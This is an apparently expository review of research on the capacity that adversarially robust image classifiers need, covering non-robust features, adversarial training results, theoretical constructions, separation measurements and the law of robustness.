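A classifier that gives every image the same label belongs in the third row. It is perfectly robust and useless.

This notion of robustness is stricter than robust accuracy. Distance is measured in the person's feature space, which doesn't include the extra feature, so a change along that feature counts as small no matter how many pixels it alters. A real attacker can change the pixels only by a limited amount, so an unnecessary feature that takes a large change to reverse would do no harm. The theorem also doesn't account for the computation needed to extract features. A network could use exactly the features a person uses and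 still have to be enormous.

The person in this framework is always right by definition, so a classifier loses no accuracy by ignoring everything the person ignores. But in the model with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, a classifier that ignores the weak ones loses almost 5 points of accuracy. Whether non-robust patterns would be useful to the classifier we want depends largely on which of the two better describes real images.

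### Capacity inside adversarially trained networks

If non-robust patterns use up capacity, a network that cannot rely on them should differ internally from one that can. Adversarially trained networks, at least, do differ internally from standard ones. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) compared standard and adversarially trained versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The adversarially trained versions were trained against perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 3.

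They first looked at the filters, the small grids of weights that a convolutional network slides across an image. Total variation measures how much neighbouring weights differ, so a low value means a smooth filter, which averages out pixel-level noise. Adversarial training reduced the average total variation from 110.20 to 63.59 in AlexNet and from 36.53 to 22.79 in GoogLeNet. In ResNet-50, the average rose slightly, from 18.35 to 19.96.

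Chen and colleagues then used images with hand-marked concepts, such as "dog" or "striped", to find what each unit responded to. Units in the robust network responded to 22.43 concepts on average, against 26.07 in the standard network. The robust network's units also tended to detect simpler things. The robust GoogLeNet had about twice as many colour detectors as the standard version and 20% fewer object detectors.

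*On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* measured how much of their capacity adversarially trained networks use. Most of a network's ability to compute complicated functions comes from ReLU units, which set negative values to zero and leave positive ones unchanged. In robust networks, more of the feature maps (the grids of values that filters produce) were almost entirely positive for every image in the dataset. A ReLU barely changes such a map, so that part of the network is almost linear. Robust networks also had more near-duplicate maps (cosine similarity above 0.95), and so fewer distinct channels. Larger training budgets generally strengthened both effects.

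Supporters of the moderate-capacity argument can take this as a sign that robust networks are larger than they need to be. The same facts are also consistent with the view that robustness requires more capacity. Chen and colleagues infer that if each robust unit computes a more restricted function, a robust network needs more units to imitate a complex standard one. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* points out that engineers use redundant signals to protect messages against noise, as in error-correcting codes. If robust networks need duplicates for the same reason, that could explain why adversarial training benefits from extra width.

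If premise 3 is right, the inference about imitation is weaker, because a robust classifier would not need to reproduce everything a standard one does. The point about redundancy is harder to dismiss. Testing whether the duplicates matter would require removing them and checking whether the network is still robust.

Premise 2 also lacks the evidence it most needs so far. If non-robust patterns had been crowding out robust features, we might expect a network that drops those patterns to use the freed capacity for additional robust features. Instead, the measurements show duplicated channels and idle non-linear units.

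Adversarial training does not remove all non-robust information, either. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* retrained the last layer of robust CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 networks on unmodified images. With an ℓ2 training budget of 3, retraining raised standard accuracy from 59.25% to 67.69% and lowered robust accuracy from 22.85% to 8.71%. With a budget of 0.5, standard accuracy rose by only 0.44 points and robust accuracy fell by only 1.14. So the network with the larger budget was still computing useful non-robust features that its original last layer mostly did not use. One suggested explanation is that these features are left over from early in training, when the attacks were still too weak to discourage them.

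A toy model gives premise 2 more direct support. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), small networks have to represent many features, 70 of them non-robust, in a limited space where features can overlap and interfere. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly those 70, however rare or common the features were in the data. This happened even in two of the settings where the standard network had room for every feature. On balance, the dropped features added interference and the kept ones reduced it. In this model, non-robust features do interfere with the rest of the network, but lack of room can't be the whole reason for dropping them.

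### When robust and non-robust features share parts

Premise 2 also assumes that a network can drop non-robust features separately. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) doubt this in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*. They suggest that many non-robust features respond to small pieces, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose, of larger, robust patterns. A small piece can predict the class very well and still be easy for an attacker to alter.

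Their test combines the two experiments of Ilyas and colleagues. They trained a ResNet-50 on the CIFAR-10 images relabelled with random classes, which should teach it only non-robust features. They then tested it on images rebuilt from robust networks, where only robust features should help. If the two kinds of features were unrelated, the network would score about 10%. It scored between 21.4% and 23.4% across rebuilt test sets made with four different training budgets.

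Some of that could come from robust features that leaked into the training images. As a control, Springer and colleagues replaced the random classes with a fixed reshuffling of the labels, so that the robust features in training pointed to the wrong class. The scores fell to between 11.1% and 14.3%. With the same control on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is about 11.1%, the scores were between 21.8% and 24.4%.

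These results suggest that some entanglement exists, though the CIFAR-10 evidence is weak once leakage is controlled for. The rebuilt images may also contain more non-robust features than the test allows for, since Crawford and colleagues found that networks trained on such images still used those features. If the entanglement is real, a network that recognises a cat's face partly through its whiskers can't delete its whisker detector to make room for something else, and must instead learn to rely less on whiskers alone.

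For certain learning tasks, *Feature Purification* (2020) develops a theory in which standard training already finds a large part of each robust feature but mixes in small amounts of many other patterns. The mixture does little harm on ordinary data, but an attacker can exploit it. In this theory, adversarial training cleans up the network's existing features rather than learning new ones or removing old ones.

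On this account, dropping non-robust patterns frees no units, which counts against premise 2. But the account still supports the argument's conclusion. If a network of ordinary size has already learned most of the robust features and only has to purify them, it may not need to be much larger to be robust.

### The accuracy that non-robust patterns provide

Standard accuracy usually falls when training discourages non-robust patterns. Using one CIFAR-10 architecture, Tsipras and colleagues measured a standard accuracy of 92.20% after standard training. Adversarial training lowered it to 89.64% at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, 86.54% at 4/255 and 79.57% at 8/255. At 8/255, mixing unmodified images into the training raised standard accuracy to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.93% to 37.56%.

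The effect of adversarial training on standard accuracy also depends on the amount of data. With only a few training images, it improved accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, because the perturbed copies acted as extra examples. As the training set grew, the gain shrank and then became a loss. This fits the model with many weak features, in which the loss persists even with unlimited data.

The loss may be avoidable for photographs. These comparisons keep the architecture fixed, so they can't show whether the loss comes from the data or the network. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* favours the network as the explanation. It cites an analysis according to which the classes in common image datasets are far enough apart for a robust and accurate classifier to exist in principle.

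People are the obvious example of an accurate and robust classifier, though perhaps an imperfect one. Tsipras and colleagues note that people score lower than trained networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle patterns that people ignore. If so, a classifier that relied on the same patterns as people might lose a little benchmark accuracy.

In medicine, that loss could matter a lot. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* studied five diagnostic tasks, all with the same network design, 32 × 32 pixel images and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. It first repeated the relabelling experiment, training networks on altered images with random new labels. These networks scored 59.24% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. Some of this accuracy may again be due to leakage from robust features.

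The study then compared standard and adversarially trained networks on ordinary test images and on copies altered by blur, noise, contrast changes and similar corruptions. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies, on two of the tasks.

| Task and training | Ordinary test images | Corrupted test images |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, standard | 88.55% | 24.89% |
| Tissue slides, adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% |
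| Retinal scans, standard | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| Retinal scans, adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% |

Discouraging non-robust features lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 2 to 12 points across the five tasks. On corrupted images, adversarial training helped in every task except chest X-rays. A hospital that always uses the same scanner might therefore reasonably want a classifier that uses non-robust features, while one that receives scans from many sources might not. However, the corruptions were artificial, and the standard networks were not trained on corrupted images. Such training might have closed some of the gap.

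Adversarial training can make a network more fragile in other ways. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* put a coloured frame 5 pixels wide around ImageNet images. The frame covered less than 9% of each image and hid almost none of the object, yet robust networks lost more than twice as much accuracy as standard ones. Robust networks rely more on simple cues such as colour, and the frame changes the overall colour of the image.

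### Ignoring changes that matter

A classifier can also ignore too much. Suppose it has to tell the letter C from the letter O, and an attacker can close the gap in a particular C within the budget. If the classifier is robust to every change within that budget, it must give the same answer before and after the gap closes, so it will be wrong about one of the two letters.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found that ordinary networks already have this problem. On MNIST and ImageNet, they could change the class-specific content of almost any image without altering the network's internal activations. They attributed this partly to the cross-entropy loss.

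Defences against small perturbations can make a classifier more likely to miss changes in what a picture shows. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes an attack that changes what an MNIST picture shows while keeping the classifier's decision the same. The attack could reduce the accuracy of both adversarially trained networks and networks with certificates to the level of random guessing, when accuracy is measured against what the altered picture shows. The paper attributes this to "overly robust" features, which stay constant even when the correct label changes. A certificate does not prevent the attack, because it only guarantees that the classifier's answer will not change.

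CIFAR-10 may have a milder form of the same problem, since Bartoldson and colleagues present images that no longer fit their original label after a change of 8/255.

The third premise therefore holds only for an attacker whose changes leave the content alone, and a norm describes such an attacker only crudely. The ideal classifier would respond to a small change that closes the gap in a C but ignore an equally large change to the background. This is harder than ignoring every change below a fixed size, so a better definition of robustness might well require more capacity than the current one.

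### Computing the features that remain

Neither of the theoretical results above tests the fourth premise. The model with one strong feature supplies that feature as an input number, and the theorem about unnecessary features assumes that the person's feature extractor is given. With photographs, a network has to compute robust features from thousands of pixel values, all of which an attacker can change at once. The argument so far does not establish how large a network this takes.

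If small networks do badly after adversarial training, the cause may be the training procedure rather than their size. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues analyse a linear classifier on data with robust and non-robust features. They treat adversarial training as a game in which the attacker and the trainer take turns, each making the best reply to the other's last move. The game has exactly one pure Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side can do better by changing only its own. They prove that this equilibrium is robust, but the alternating moves may never reach it.

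The example with 10,000 weak features shows how this can happen. The trainer starts with positive weights on the weak features, and the attacker shifts their mean from 0.03$y$ to −0.03$y$. The trainer's best reply is to make the weights negative. The attacker then raises the mean to 0.09$y$, so the trainer makes the weights positive again, and the cycle repeats. In practice, adversarial training adjusts the weights in small steps instead of refitting them completely each time, so it may not cycle like this. But the one-weight robust classifier exists whether or not training finds it.

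## The argument that robust decision boundaries are more complex

The case for larger models is mainly an attack on the fourth premise, that a network of moderate size can compute the robust features. It begins with a drawing by Mądry and colleagues, in which a straight line separates two groups of points. The square around each point contains every input that an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget can reach from that point. The line cuts through some of the squares, so an attacker can move the points at their centers to the wrong side. A boundary can separate the two groups without cutting through any square, but it has to bend.

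Three points can reproduce the effect. Suppose there are blue points at (0, 0.5) and (6, 0.5), a red point at (3, −0.5), and a budget of 1. The horizontal axis separates the points, but no straight line can separate the squares around them, because the blue squares reach down to −0.5 and the red square between them reaches up to 0.5. The squares don't touch, so a boundary can still separate them by running under the first blue square, over the red one and under the second blue one. Each further point in an alternating row adds roughly one more bend.

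Part of this argument holds for any data. Each square contains its own point, so a boundary that separates all the squares also separates all the points. The simplest classifier that gets every attacked example right is therefore at least as complex as the simplest one that gets every unmodified example right. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the robust classifier is simpler only because it gives up some standard accuracy.

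Even if robust decision boundaries are more complex, a robust network need not be larger than today's ordinary networks, which may be far larger than their task requires. The extra complexity depends on where the data points lie, and Mądry and colleagues placed theirs to illustrate the idea.

### Nakkiran's two constructions

Nakkiran lists three possible reasons why researchers have failed to train accurate robust classifiers. Such a classifier may take more examples to learn, more computation to find, or more capacity to represent. He then constructs tasks in which the third reason is provably correct, however much data and computation are available.

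One is the task described earlier, in which each input number equals the label $y$ with probability 0.51 and $-y$ otherwise, so each number averages 0.02$y$. (Nakkiran writes 0.01, a slip that doesn't affect the argument.) The plain sum is accurate on unmodified inputs but fails when an adversary can change each number by up to 1/2.

Choosing different weights does not help. The attacker can shift any weighted sum by half the total size of its weights, while the sum's average lead in the right direction is at most 0.02 times that total, so the shift is at least 25 times as large as the lead.

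Using fewer numbers makes the rule more robust but almost useless. A rule that uses a single number is right 51% of the time, with or without an attack. Adding up three numbers raises standard accuracy to 51.5% but cuts robust accuracy to 13.3%, because the rule withstands the attack only if all three are correct. Nakkiran proves that every rule that adds up some subset of the numbers has this kind of trade-off. Rounding each number to +1 or −1 before adding removes the trade-off in Nakkiran's example, whereas in the model of Tsipras and colleagues every classifier faces it.

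This example counts against the second premise, that non-robust patterns take up capacity that robust features could have used. All the numbers are alike, so no fragile input is displacing a robust one. The robust feature is a different function of the same numbers, and dropping inputs will not produce it. The example only slightly weakens the fourth premise, though, because two ReLU units per number can do the rounding exactly.

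Nakkiran's other construction is a direct challenge to the fourth premise. The input is a string $z$ of $n$ random bits plus one extra number. A fixed function $g$ assigns 0 or 1 to every string, and this is the label:

$$x = (\varepsilon\, g(z),\; z), \qquad y = g(z).$$

The extra number determines the label, so a classifier that reads only this number is always right on unperturbed inputs. But an attacker with a budget of ε can set it to the same value for every input, and then only the bits carry information about the label. If ε is below 1/2, rounding restores the bits, so a classifier that rounds them and computes $g$ is perfectly robust.

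The size of that classifier depends on $g$. If $g$ assigns its values at random, it generally has no description shorter than a table with one entry per string, which for 100 bits means about 10³⁰ entries. Nakkiran proves that, for a suitably hard $g$, any classifier that runs in less than exponential time does barely better than guessing under attack. In his full version, the easy feature is hidden in the differences between many pairs of numbers, so no single number stands out and random noise does not destroy the feature.

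Two premises of the moderate-capacity argument clearly hold in this task: the fragile number helps an ordinary classifier, and a robust classifier doesn't need it. But ignoring that number saves only one weight, while computing the robust feature may require 10³⁰ weights.

Nakkiran concedes that such a hard function is unlikely to appear in nature, and suggests using one that is hard only for networks of a given size. The argument still depends on the choice of $g$. If the label were whether most of the bits equal 1, a small network could classify robustly, and the moderate-capacity argument would hold for this task.

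### A robust classifier that needs the fragile feature

In both of Nakkiran's tasks, the robust classifier doesn't need any fragile features. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) construct a task where it needs at least one. Their input is again one number followed by a string of bits. The number is above a threshold for one class and below it for the other, so a linear rule classifies every unmodified input correctly.

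Suppose that the number is within 0.2 of the threshold for half of the inputs and between 0.4 and 0.6 away for the other half. An attacker with a budget just under 0.2 can push nearly all of the first half to the wrong side, but none of the second. The parity of $k$ chosen bits (whether an odd number of them equal 1) matches the label for the inputs near the threshold and is the opposite of the label for those far from it.

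Parity alone is right half the time, and the linear rule is right about half the time under attack, so the robust classifier combines the two. If the number is more than 0.2 from the threshold, the classifier uses the number. Otherwise, it rounds the bits and uses their parity.

This counts against the third premise, that the classifier we want has no use for non-robust patterns. A classifier that discarded the number because it is often fragile could only guess. The example also shows that robustness can require a non-linear function. No linear rule can compute the parity of $k$ bits when $k \geq 2$, and a polynomial needs degree $k$ to do so. But a ReLU network can compute parity with about $k$ hidden units, so the robust classifier is more complex without having to be large.

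Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues looked for a similar effect in CIFAR-10. To each image they added a faint pattern that depended only on the image's class and changed every pixel value by 8/255. Networks trained in the standard way used only the added patterns, while those trained with PGD adversarial training, at an attack budget of 6/255, also used the original images.

As the network learned to combine the two sources, the curvature of its loss (how sharply the loss bends as the pixels change) rose steeply before levelling off. A second dataset left out everything in the pictures that overlapped with the patterns. The network could then be robust using only one source, and the curvature stayed low.

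So the need to combine features can make a real network's function more non-linear. However, the experiment used the same 18-layer ResNet architecture on both datasets, so the network already had enough capacity for the extra complexity.

### Counting the capacity needed to fit the training data

One can also ask how much capacity a model needs to fit every possible labelling of the data, rather than construct a hard task. In *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) consider any $N$ points that lie more than 2δ apart, with any assignment of two labels. An ordinary fit only has to label each point correctly, while a robust fit must give that label to the whole ball of radius δ around the point.

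Gao and colleagues measure capacity by VC dimension (how many points a family of functions can label in every possible way). An ordinary fit is possible with networks whose VC dimension is at most of order $N \log N$. They prove that a robust fit requires a VC dimension of at least order $Nd$, where $d$ is the number of values in each input.

The factor $d$ comes from the ball around each training point that a robust classifier must label correctly. Suppose $d$ test points lie very close to a common centre, in mutually perpendicular directions from it, and are coloured red and blue in any way. A flat surface separates the two colours. Two much larger balls, one on each side of the surface and almost touching, can then cover the red points and the blue points respectively. A family that can robustly fit any two training points can give these balls the right colours, so it can produce every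 colouring of the $d$ test points. With $N$ training points there are $N/2$ such pairs of balls, so a family that can robustly fit any $N$ training points can produce every colouring of $Nd/2$ test points.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so $Nd$ is about 154 million, while $N \log N$ is less than a million. These figures are only rough orders of magnitude because the bounds leave out constant factors. They are also not parameter counts, because a network's VC dimension grows with its depth as well as its number of parameters. A deep network can therefore reach a given VC dimension with fewer parameters than a shallow one.

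*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) directly bounds the number of parameters that ReLU networks need to separate two classes. It also covers robust generalisation, meaning low error on new inputs under attack. The table shows how the required number of parameters grows, where exp(d) stands for any growth that is exponential in $d$.

| Task | Enough parameters | Necessary parameters |
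|---|---|---|
| Fit N training points robustly | about Nd | about √(Nd) |
| Generalise robustly, well-separated classes | exp(d) | exp(d) |
| Generalise robustly, classes that a flat boundary also separates | exp(d) | exp(d) |
| Generalise robustly, data on a k-dimensional surface | about exp(k) | exp(k) |

For the training data, these bounds do little to weaken the fourth premise. On CIFAR-10, $\sqrt{Nd}$ is about 12,000 and $Nd$ is about 154 million, and researchers already train networks with more parameters than the larger figure. Li and colleagues leave open where in this range the true requirement lies. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) tightens the bounds and finds that the requirement depends on the ratio of the perturbation budget to the separation between differently labelled points. Budgets that are small compared with the gaps between classes may therefore require few extra parameters.

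### Exponential size for new inputs

The exponential bounds are a much more serious objection. But the bound for classes that are merely well separated has little to do with attacks, because such classes can wind around each other so intricately that even ordinary classification takes an exponentially large network. The result for classes that a flat boundary separates is more telling, because a linear classifier is enough for ordinary classification there.

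Its proof extends the alternating row of red and blue points to many dimensions. The row becomes a grid over all but one of the coordinates. Each grid position has one point, placed slightly above or below a flat middle surface, with the side chosen arbitrarily. The side determines the point's class, so the surface separates the classes perfectly, but an attacker can erase the small difference in height. A robust classifier must therefore determine the correct side from the grid position alone, and because the sides were chosen arbitrarily, there is no pattern to make this easier.

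With classes 0.2 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, the grid has five places along each of its coordinates. It has about 2 million places in total if inputs have 10 coordinates, and 2 × 10¹³ if they have 20. Li and colleagues prove that, for some arrangement of sides, any network with fewer than exponentially many parameters has a robust error above a fixed constant. Their bound applies to errors on new inputs, whereas the law of robustness applies to smooth fits to training data.

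The fourth premise might still hold, because photographs do not fill the space of possible pixel values. If the data lie on a curved surface with only $k$ dimensions, the required size is roughly exponential in $k$ instead of $d$. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10 numbers can describe an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels. If the size grew as 5 to the power of the dimension, it would be about 10 million for 10 dimensions and about 10⁵⁴⁸ for 784.

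The proven bound is larger than this because its exponent also contains the logarithm of $d$. The theorem assumes that the attacker can only move an image to another point on the same surface. A real attacker can move it off the surface by changing pixels in ways that don't occur in natural images, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a network of this size withstands the attacks researchers use.

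Li and colleagues conjecture that the low robust test accuracy of current networks is due to limited expressive power rather than the training algorithms. If this is right, the fourth premise is false. But they prove only that some well-separated classes require an exponentially large network, and the classes in the proof have arbitrary labels at every place on the grid. They warn that real data may have further structure that makes robust classification easier.

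CIFAR-10 evidently has such structure. On the grid, a network much too small to store the table would do little better than guessing under attack. On CIFAR-10, guessing gives 10%, but the leading network on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 73.71%, so the labels of photographs are far more regular than the worst case. The remaining errors might still come from images whose labels are hard to compute robustly, but we cannot tell from a worst-case bound how many such images there are.

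### How far apart the classes lie

The drawing by Mądry and colleagues assumes that squares around points of different classes do not overlap. If they did, no classifier of any size could be right everywhere inside them. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked this assumption on four image datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of ImageNet). For each training image, they found the nearest neighbour from another class in ℓ∞ distance.

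| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance between classes | Distance divided by budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 |

The squares are separate whenever the last number is above 2, as it is for all four datasets, except for a few duplicate or very noisy images in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. The MNIST squares would be separate even at the larger budget of 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used, where the ratio is about 2.5. Test images are slightly further from the training images of other classes than training images are.

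Yang and colleagues then prove that separation of this kind is enough for an accurate and robust classifier to exist. Suppose that any two images from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. The classifier measures the distance from its input to the nearest possible image of each class and picks the closest class. An unmodified image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from every other. If an attacker moves it by less than $r$, it is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from the others, so the classifier's answer doesn't change. The distances also change smoothly, by at most as much as the image moves.

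This supports the third premise, because a robust classifier then need not lose accuracy by ignoring non-robust patterns. Yang and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't cover the model of Tsipras and colleagues, in which the classes overlap. The proof also doesn't establish how large a robust classifier must be. Computing the distance to a class requires knowing every image in it, and Li and colleagues reply that a network of moderate size may be unable to approximate the result.

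One can replace the full classes with the training images and assign each input the class of its nearest training image. On CIFAR-10, this rule fits the training set robustly at more than three times the usual perturbation budget, but it stores 154 million numbers, which is again $Nd$. It may still fail on new images. Yang and colleagues measured how far test images are from other classes, but not how close they are to training images of their own class. A test image of a frog can be 0.22 from the nearest training image of a truck and farther from every training image of a frog, in which case the rule misclassifies it.

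The measurements also cover only the photographs in the datasets. As Bartoldson and colleagues found, a change of 8/255 can make a CIFAR-10 image stop fitting its label, although no photograph of another class lies within 0.2 of it. The true boundary between classes can therefore be much closer to an image than the nearest photograph from another class is. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that separation in a finite sample does not prove that the underlying classes are separated.

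Their training experiments also bear on the dispute with Li and colleagues. An adversarially trained network withstood a ten-step PGD attack on about 93% of CIFAR-10 training images but only 43.5% of test images. The network had enough capacity to fit the training images robustly but did not generalise robustly, as one would expect from the bounds of Li and colleagues.

Yang and colleagues attribute more of the problem to training. They added dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training to reduce overfitting, to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. Without enlarging the network, this raised robust test accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% and cut the gap between training and test accuracy from 43 points to 26. A lack of expressive power therefore can't account for all of the lost robustness. But test accuracy rose by less than 4 points, so a shortage of capacity or data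 could still explain much of the loss.

### Human vision as an existence proof

Nakkiran first rejects the idea that no robust classifier exists, on the grounds that people seem to classify images robustly. This step matters because if robust classification were impossible, we could learn nothing about capacity from its difficulty.

The observation is weaker than it sounds, because nobody can compute the gradient of a person's answers with respect to the pixels. Elsayed and colleagues had to use perturbations designed to fool networks, and even those influenced people's choices. Measured human robustness is therefore an upper bound on true robustness, as is a network's accuracy when it has been tested only with weak attacks.

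If people really are robust to small changes, though, that would support the third premise, because it would show that a good classifier can manage without fragile patterns. It would not support the fourth, because the human visual system has billions of neurons, which is far more than moderate capacity. It also would not show that a robust classifier has to be that large. People use the same system to judge distance, follow movement and recognise thousands of kinds of objects, and nobody knows how much of it they need to tell a frog from a truck.

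## How many parameters a smooth fit to the data requires

A group of theorems known as the law of robustness helps estimate how large a robust classifier has to be. Bubeck and Sellke proved the general version in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). About $n$ parameters are enough to fit $n$ noisy data points, each a list of $d$ values, because solving $n$ equations usually takes $n$ unknowns. They proved that a smooth fit needs about $nd$ parameters.

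A smooth function here has a small Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest ratio of a change in output to the change in input that causes it. Suppose a model outputs +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and its prediction is the sign of the output. To flip a prediction, an attacker has to change the output by at least 1, so they must move the input by at least 1/$L$ in ℓ2 distance. Inputs in the theorems are scaled to a length of about 1. With $L$ = 1, the attacker has to move an input by at least about its own length, but with $L$ = 50, moving it by 2% of its length may be enough.

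### One neuron per data point

The law began as a conjecture about networks with a single hidden layer of $k$ neurons. In *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020) considered random points on a sphere with random labels of +1 or −1. They conjectured that any such network that fits all $n$ labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least order $\sqrt{n/k}$. Earlier work had shown that about $n/d$ neurons can fit the labels. If the conjecture holds, a network that small has a Lipschitz constant of order $\sqrt{d}$, and it takes about $n$ neurons to bring the constant down to a fixed value. Each neuron has about $d$ weights, so the number of parameters rises from about $n$ to about $nd$.

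A network with $n$ neurons is enough for a smooth fit if each training point $x_i$ gets its own neuron, with output $10\,y_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i\cdot x - 0.9)$. This output is zero except within about 26 degrees of $x_i$, and it reaches $y_i$ at $x_i$ itself. Random points in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so these regions don't overlap, and the sum of the neurons fits every label with a Lipschitz constant of at most 10. A smaller network has to use each neuron for several points, and the conjecture is that this makes the network steeper.

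Bubeck and colleagues also trained networks on such data and measured each network's steepest slope. As $d$ grew, the slope stayed roughly constant when $k = n$ and rose roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$ when $k = 10n/d$.

### The general law

Bubeck and Sellke extended the idea to almost any family of models with $p$ adjustable parameters. Write σ² for the noise level, the average variance of the label once the input is known. A model whose mean squared error on the training data is below σ² by some margin τ must have fitted part of the noise. They prove that, with high probability, every model $f$ in the family that does this satisfies

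$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\tau}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

where ≳ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The table shows what this means for two image datasets if $d$ is the number of values in each image and the factor τ/σ is about 1.

| Dataset | Images, $n$ | Values per image, $d$ | $nd$ | Lower bound on $L$ with $p = n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 784 | 4.7 × 10⁷ | 28 |
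| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 3,072 | 1.5 × 10⁸ | 55 |

For the WideResNets that Bartoldson and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, the bound would be about 5 with 6 million parameters and 0.7 with 316 million.

The theorem establishes how the required number of parameters grows with $n$ and $d$, but not the number a particular dataset requires, so these figures are illustrations rather than guarantees. In *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, Peter (2026) gives a version with explicit constants and notes that they are not optimised. For data the size of CIFAR-10, that version guarantees a Lipschitz constant above 1 only for models with fewer than about 150 parameters, far too few to fit 50,000 random labels.

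The growth rate in the bound is the best possible. A model can store every training point and its label, which takes $n(d+1)$ numbers, and place a smooth bump of height $y_i$ around each point. This model fits the data exactly, with a Lipschitz constant that doesn't grow with $n$ or $d$. For $p$ between about $n$ and $nd$, storing only $p/n$ coordinates of each point gives a smaller, steeper model that matches the bound.

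The product $nd$ also appears in the VC-dimension bound of Gao and colleagues, which concerns families that can robustly fit any labelling of any well-separated points. The law applies instead to typical random data, and it also shows how much smoothness is lost with fewer parameters. Li and colleagues showed only that a robust fit needs about $\sqrt{nd}$ parameters. Depth may account for the difference. For a network with $D$ layers, the law in its basic form becomes $\sqrt{nd/(Dp)}$, so an extremely deep network, with $D$ close to $p$, could be smooth with only about $\sqrt{nd}$ parameters. Bubeck and Sellke show that $D$ drops out of the bound if the layers together do not amplify their input too much.

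### Why a small family has no smooth fit

The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are coin flips and the model has to fit them exactly. Leaving out constants, it goes as follows:

1. Choose one function with Lipschitz constant $L$ before looking at the data. In high dimensions, such a function is close to its average on almost every input. That average is at least 1 away from one of the two labels, say −1, so the chance that the function outputs −1 on a random input is at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$.
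2. About half of the $n$ points have the label −1, and the function has to output −1 on all of them. The points are independent, so the chances multiply to about $e^{-nd/L^2}$.
3. In a family of $N$ functions, the probability that at least one fits is at most $N e^{-nd/L^2} = e^{\log N - nd/L^2}$.
4. A family with $p$ parameters contains infinitely many functions, but a fine grid of parameter values includes a near copy of each. With 1,000 grid values per parameter, $N = 1{,}000^p$ and $\log N$ is about $7p$.
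5. A fit is therefore extremely unlikely unless $p$ is at least of order $nd/L^2$. Solving for $L$ gives $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

For approximate fits, Bubeck and Sellke write each label as $y_i = g(x_i) + z_i$, where $g(x_i)$ is the expected label and $z_i$ the noise. Expanding the squared error shows that it can fall clearly below σ² only if $f(x_i)z_i$ is positive on average, so the model's outputs have to correlate with the noise. For one fixed smooth function, this correlation is almost always tiny, because the function's outputs hardly vary and the noise averages out. Only a very large family is likely to contain a function whose outputs correlate strongly enough with the noise by chance.

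### What the assumptions do

The first step relies on isoperimetry. A distribution has this property if, for some constant $c$, every bounded function with Lipschitz constant $L$ satisfies

$$\Pr\big[\,|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f| \ge t\,\big] \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\right) \quad \text{for all } t \ge 0.$$

Gaussian points of length about 1 satisfy it with $c$ = 1. If $d$ = 3,072 and $L$ = 1, the function's output is within 0.1 of its average on all but about one input in 2 million.

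On a single cloud of this kind, a model with a small Lipschitz constant therefore gives nearly the same output for nearly every new input, so it cannot classify them. It can fit the training labels only by changing its output near the training points, as the model made of bumps does. The theorem also covers mixtures of such clouds, which matter more for classification because a smooth model can output +1 throughout one cloud and −1 throughout another.

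Label noise is necessary because without it, a simple smooth rule could generate all the labels, and a tiny family of functions containing that rule would fit them perfectly.

The fourth step needs bounded parameters and outputs that change smoothly with them. Without a bound, a single real number can act as an index into an enormous list of functions. Bubeck and Sellke use this to construct a three-layer network with one adjustable parameter. With high probability, some value of that parameter fits at least three quarters of the random labels on up to about $2^d/100$ points. The network's Lipschitz constant is only of order $d^{3/2}$, far below what the law would require for so many points. Its activation function is contrived, and they don't know how to write it down.

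*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the original conjecture, up to a logarithmic factor, without a bound on the weights for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units or other piecewise-linear activations. Each ReLU unit puts a crease in the function along a flat surface, and creases along different surfaces cannot cancel. If no slope exceeds $L$, the slope cannot change by more than $2L$ at a crease, which limits the effect of each unit however large its weights are.

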